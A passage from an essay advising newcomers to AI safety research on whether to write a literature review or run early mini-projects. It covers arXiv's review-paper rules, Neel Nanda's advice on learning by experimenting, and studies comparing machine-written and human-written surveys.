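Because these reviews were selected for their wide readership, it is also hard to say why they did well. One came with a dataset and another with frank opinions, but their success is not enough reason to recommend either feature, because plenty of obscure reviews may have them too. The authors' experience and the timing are equally good explanations. In 2022 there were few up-to-date overviews of alignment, so a decent one filled an obvious gap.

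### Publishing a review now

All three papers went up on arXiv before October 2025, when its computer science section began requiring peer review for review papers and position papers, which argue for a view. Such a paper must now have passed peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider it, and the author has to supply proof of acceptance. Without that proof, arXiv will probably reject the paper, according to the news site The Decoder. Acceptance at a conference workshop, where a lot of early-career work appears, generally isn't enough.

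The reason was that language models had made it easy to produce a plausible review, and volunteer moderators could not keep up with the volume. Submissions had risen across arXiv, but computer science was the worst affected, according to a passage from the announcement quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. arXiv also complained that most of the reviews it received were little more than annotated bibliographies. A newcomer who summarises papers one after another without comparing them will produce the same kind of review.

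According to The Decoder, reviews were never an official content type on arXiv, so moderators had been accepting them at their discretion. The rule doesn't apply to ordinary research papers, though other subject areas may also adopt it.

Getting an arXiv account approved has also become harder. Until January 2026, a first-time author could usually post with an email address from a university or research institute. According to Library Learning Space (2026), since 21 January first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, unless they have already posted in the same section. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the change was a response to fraudulent submissions. It may be a small obstacle for someone in a mentorship programme, since a mentor who publishes there can endorse them, but someone working alone has to find a stranger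 who is willing to do it.

A newcomer can also join a paper that somebody else submits. Under the rules in *Math Endorsement*, which apply to mathematics, an author may get automatic endorsement after claiming a paper that a co-author submitted, if they also have an institutional email address. Many newcomers have left university or never worked at an institute, so this route won't help everyone.

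In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new submissions a month. Hardly any first-time author will want to post more than that, but a mentor who submits for several teams might, and would then have to choose which team waits.

The penalty for careless use of AI has also grown. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked language-model output, such as references to papers that don't exist. The risk is greater for a review than for most papers because a review cites so many sources. Before submission, someone on the team should open every source on the list, including those a teammate has already summarised.

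A newcomer can still publish in several ways. The easiest is a forum post, which needs no endorsement or peer review and worked well for Larsen and Lifland. A newcomer can post a review on the last day of a three-month programme and get corrections from readers the same week. Employers outside AI safety may give a post less weight than a paper, and on a busy forum it can drop out of view within days.

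Publishing in a journal takes longer but counts for more. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* considers surveys, and once it accepts one, the team can cite the acceptance when submitting to arXiv. Reviewers will want a real comparison of the literature and an account of what remains unsolved, and their reports are likely to arrive after the programme has ended. A team that chooses a journal should agree at the start who will handle revisions after everyone returns to their jobs or courses.

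The last option is to do some original research and write it up as a paper, with the literature as background. Kirchner and colleagues reported a new dataset and tested a classifier, so their paper could reasonably count as research under the current rule. A mini-project that tests one disputed claim from the literature might be enough for a short research paper. Retitling a review would not be enough, because moderators judge a paper by its content.

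## The case for starting with original work

Neel Nanda supervises mechanistic interpretability research at MATS, and many of the people he works with are new to the field. When he was new to AI safety himself, he spent a few months trying to get into alignment, found the field confusing, and wrote an overview called *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*. It is undated, but his notes in it suggest that he wrote it around the time he moved from an internship at DeepMind to a job under the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. The overview took him about 20 hours, and he ran it by about 20 people. It groups research by motive, such as addressing one particular way AI could cause a catastrophe, or making basic concepts less confused. Nanda published part of it, abandoned the rest, and later labelled it "extremely out of date".

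By September 2025 he was telling newcomers to interpretability not to spend months reading papers before writing any code, which he called a common mistake among academic types. He advised them to learn the minimum first and the rest by doing research. His own start doesn't necessarily conflict with this advice, because he allows up to a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours, for the basics, and a 20-hour overview would fit into that. We can't tell whether he would have learned more from 20 hours of experiments.

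### A month of basics, then experiments

The first month of Nanda's plan is mostly programming. The newcomer builds a small language model from scratch and learns a few techniques well enough to code them. These include activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which parts matter, and linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept in the activations. As an exercise, the newcomer gets a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then uses them to make a small model's answers more cheerful. The method is the same subtraction of average activations that representation engineers use for honesty.

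Beginners spend the next two to four weeks on mini-projects of one to five days each. Nanda expects people to throw these away, so the choice of problem hardly matters. Someone who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends it's fine to pick another problem. Each project ends with at least an hour reviewing what worked and what didn't. Beginners can put off learning to choose good problems because feedback on that skill is so slow. In the meantime, they can get a problem from a mentor or make a small extension to an existing paper.

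Later the projects grow into sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint the researcher decides whether to continue, and Nanda's default is to move on unless the work looks really promising. At this stage the researcher also comes up with ideas and writes up results in public.

Nanda still wants beginners to read. In their first month, they should read some papers between coding exercises. They should also give a language model a primer by Ferrando and colleagues, then explain each technique to the model so it can correct them. His beginners therefore already rely on somebody else's synthesis. Once they care about novelty, they should check whether anyone has already done the work. They also need to know the standard methods and comparisons in their area, or nobody will believe their results.

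He also warns that newcomers who catch up by reading the literature often choose topics that the field has lost interest in. His example is the long run of papers making small improvements to sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations down into simpler features. Someone writing a literature review could easily make the same mistake, since fifty papers on a method look like evidence that researchers still favor it, but a specialist could correct the mistake in one email.

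Nanda's reasons for experimenting early are strongest where experiments are quick and inexpensive. He describes interpretability as unusually easy to learn alone because it needs little computing power and gives quick feedback, and he suggests making a new graph every few minutes if the experiments are short enough. Other questions, such as whether governments would comply with a treaty on AI chips, can't be tested that quickly. He also relies on his own experience, including with MATS participants who often publish at a top conference within months of starting, but they had passed a selective application and met with a mentor every week.

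### Delay

*7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* lists as its first trap the belief that one must be up to date on the literature before contributing ideas. It suggests writing down naive hypotheses early, and estimates that getting near the frontier of alignment knowledge takes six months to a year. One commenter pointed out that if advanced AI is two or three years away, two years of preparation uses up most of the time available.

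This is a good argument against reading without an end date, but a much weaker one against a review that takes a week. A review that fills a three-month programme is harder to defend, because the newcomer gives up a mentored research project to write it and may not get another place. The post also includes a reminder that each trap has an opposite, such as never learning the relevant mathematics.

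### Other people's framing

A second reason in the same post for not reading first is that other people's ideas are hard to ignore once you know them. One listener remembers the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advising new graduate students to try to solve a problem themselves for months before reading the literature. The mathematician Richard Hamming similarly recommended getting the problem reasonably clear and then refusing to look at any answers until you have thought it through.

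Hinton's success is weak evidence for his advice, because we don't hear from the students who ignored the literature and failed. In a discussion among effective altruists about balancing reading and thinking, one researcher noted that a person could waste two weeks working towards a solution they could have found in an afternoon with the right review article. Another participant in these debates guessed that more than 95% of new AI PhD students at Berkeley, a very selective programme, arrive with bad ideas, often because they don't know the existing work or have misunderstood the field's goals.

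Each side may be right about different jobs. Rohin Shah has suggested that it matters whether someone wants truer beliefs or new ideas. Someone advising a government needs to know what the leading researchers think and why, but someone who produces ideas for others to filter may do better with an unusual mixture of knowledge, even if many of the ideas turn out to be wrong.

A reviewer can also get most of the benefit of thinking first in very little time. Lintz, who advises writing out one's own answer first, sometimes spends 15 to 60 minutes sketching a model of the question before he reads the literature. Hamming's advice also allows for a review, since he thought researchers should read more to find problems than to find solutions. A newcomer could review the unsolved problems, stop before the section on proposed solutions, and try to solve one of the problems.

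### Judging papers without experience

The objection about judgement is harder to answer, because anyone writing a review has to decide which papers to believe, and a newcomer has little to go on. Nanda warns that many papers are misleading or simply false, and that a well-known co-author is no guarantee. He is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false. If he can miss that, a beginner reviewing other people's papers will miss such errors too.

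One beginner who had spent about 75 hours on first steps in alignment advised others to write up their own ideas before writing distillations, because bad distillations do harm. The reasoning is sensible, since readers can easily ignore a bad idea in a newcomer's post, but a wrong summary can mislead people who never open the original. sevdeawesome's review of weak-to-strong generalization only partly fits this pattern, because its summaries held up fairly well and its original proposal was the weakest part.

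A narrow question makes a newcomer's inexperience less of a problem. Judging whether interpretability is promising takes years of experience, but a newcomer mostly needs patience to check whether six papers tested their method on more than one model. A specialist can then read the draft for errors the newcomer missed. A newcomer who can't find a specialist with time to do this should make smaller claims.

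### What newcomers do better than experts

New researchers have more free time and fewer other duties than senior ones. Citing this, a governance researcher near the end of a PhD advised beginners to act like start-up founders, who test cheap versions of a product on customers and change course when nobody wants it. The researcher thought 80 to 100% of a beginner's project ideas are bad, and so suggested writing down at least ten and asking someone senior to pick the best. The researcher also told beginners to strongly consider empirical work, because they are unlikely to have brilliant theoretical insights but can do the drudgery that established researchers avoid.

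A newcomer to governance can collect original data in a day without running a computer experiment. The objection that there are fewer quick experiments than in interpretability is therefore weaker for governance than for theory, where it mostly holds. The researcher's own examples came from governance. When AI researchers reacted angrily to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, the researcher spent a day collecting and cataloguing their tweets. Colleagues were surprisingly excited, and the work grew into a case study for the PhD. The researcher also collected original data through about 40 interviews with AI researchers.

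Reviewing also involves drudgery, and a patient beginner can do the searching and tabulating as well as anyone. But language models can keep at this work for even longer, so a beginner's patience is less of an advantage.

### Arb's map and its errors

Arb Research, the consultancy that assessed AISC, also produces the yearly *Shallow Review*. The 2025 edition organises about 800 links under roughly 70 research agendas, up from about 300 links in 2024. According to *Methodology*, the team collected every Alignment Forum post, arXiv papers matching certain search terms, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. Language models filtered the links for relevance and assigned them to agendas, but they systematically left things out, so people went through the filtered list again by hand. The team also had AI build a new classification from the papers, but the results "weren't very good".

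A newcomer can't match this on coverage but could go deeper. The team spent only about two hours on each entry, so someone with 40 hours could spend twenty times as long on a single agenda.

Errors got through as well, even though Arb asked ten friends to review the draft and 50 specialists for a quick check. After publication, someone from AE Studio, a company whose alignment work the review covers, reported that three of the company's listed outputs had correct links but invented titles. The entry also cited a critique that didn't exist, with a placeholder for a web address. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible. Arb's team replied to another reader that they had written the review entirely themselves and had disclosed how they used language models. Anyone who had clicked all four links would have found the problem in a few minutes.

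### Reviews on request

Cirstea warned in 2023 that his review project would matter less if language models got good at this sort of work, and they have. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) tested OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer with citations, then critiques and revises the draft. Doctoral students and postdocs wrote answers to 108 research questions in their own fields, spending about an hour on each. Sixteen experts compared these answers with OpenScholar's and preferred OpenScholar's 51% of the time when it ran on a small model and 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred answers from GPT-4o without the search system only 32% of the time.

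The machine's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, so Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of them. Experts preferred the shortened answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length ones, so length explains little of the result. The larger limitation is that a person's one-hour answer is very different from a 40-hour review.

*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares complete machine-written reviews with human-written ones. Its system follows citations in both directions, takes structured notes on the full text of each paper, groups and compares the papers, and checks its citations as it writes. Expert judges, who didn't know which text was which, preferred the system's reviews in 83.3% of comparisons for overall quality, 100% for depth and 50% for writing. The result rests on only 24 judgements, but it is still striking for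 a newcomer who hoped to contribute a well-organised summary.

The citations were much worse than the prose. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSurvey scored 0.630 for whether its citations supported its claims and 0.569 for whether the cited papers were relevant. A language model did this grading, and the main comparison covers only AI systems, so it doesn't show how human surveys would score. But 99.6% of the references were valid, whereas in the OpenScholar tests, GPT-4o without search invented 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% in biomedicine. The typical error has changed from a paper that doesn't exist to a real paper that doesn't support the sentence, which takes much longer to find.

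Commercial tools have had the same problem to a lesser degree. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the linked page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

AI systems also choose different papers than experts do. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven research agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys about language models. The best agent found 20.92% of the papers that the human authors had cited, and the best of three newer agents found 25.14%. Some of the agents' other choices may have been good, since two experts wouldn't cite identical lists either. Still, an agent that misses three-quarters of an expert's sources has probably missed some important ones.

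A newcomer therefore has a smaller job than Cirstea's team took on in 2024. Summaries of published papers are now easy to produce, and arXiv's rule on reviews makes reviews harder to publish there. A review can still be useful if its author opens every source, records whether it supports the claim it is cited for, and asks researchers what they left out of their papers. A reader who asks a chatbot for an overview is unlikely to do this slow work.

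### Learning when AI does the writing

If the main purpose is to learn, it matters less whether anyone else needs the review, but a newcomer risks letting AI do the work they would learn from. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) compares a "lazy" review, for which a language model chose the papers and wrote the text, with versions that people corrected using their own reading. It found that the lazy review looked competent at first but lacked depth and reliability. It also points out that reading a review is not like having read the papers.

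In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Everyone then took a test without help. The students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

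This is good news for newcomers who use AI as a tutor. Most students who used AI asked it for explanations, and they did better than the comparison group in both sessions. The students who had AI write for them handed in better essays at first, but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. The second finding is much weaker than the first because students chose how to use the AI, and only 9% of its users, probably fewer than ten people, relied on it mainly to do the work.

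The students with AI also spent a smaller share of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, yet they learned more. That complicates the argument from the school experiments on writing. Perhaps writing helps mainly because it makes people notice what they don't understand, and a good tutor can do that too. Contractor and Reyes also mention that Shen and Tamkin found software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library substantially worse with AI. Both experiments were much shorter than the weeks a newcomer spends on a review.

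### Forty hours of each

At Slama's rate of a day per paper, a newcomer with one free working week could read five papers but would have no time to write the review. Someone who reads faster, or reads only the relevant parts closely, might get through eight and still have a day to write the draft and a day to correct it. In the same week, the newcomer could instead do five one-day mini-projects or one five-day mini-project.

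| | A 40-hour review | 40 hours of mini-projects |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | What researchers disagree about, which evidence they rely on, and whom to ask | How to run an experiment, fix it when it breaks, and doubt a result that looks good |
| Tests | Whether the person can compare sources patiently and commit to a verdict | Whether the person can work while confused and drop an idea that isn't working |
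| Leaves to show | A finished text | Often nothing, unless the person writes up one project |

Mini-projects are a better test of fit for experimental research because they provide feedback during the week. People notice when their code doesn't run, but someone writing a literature review can misunderstand a paper on Monday, build on the mistake until Friday while enjoying the work, and learn of it only if a specialist replies. A review is a better test for someone considering policy research, where much of the work is reading and synthesis.

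The review has the advantage in the last row, but a smaller one than it used to have. Nanda thinks hiring managers look for evidence that is hard to fake, and an employer who receives a tidy review can no longer assume that the applicant read the papers. Code has the same problem now that language models write so much of it. Showing the work behind the result can help in both cases. For a review, that could be the table of sources with the reasons for each verdict, and any corrections from specialists. For an experiment, it could be code that the employer can rerun and a short account of what failed. Nanda often thinks well of people who publish a careful negative result, so even an unsuccessful mini-project can be worth the extra day it takes to write up.
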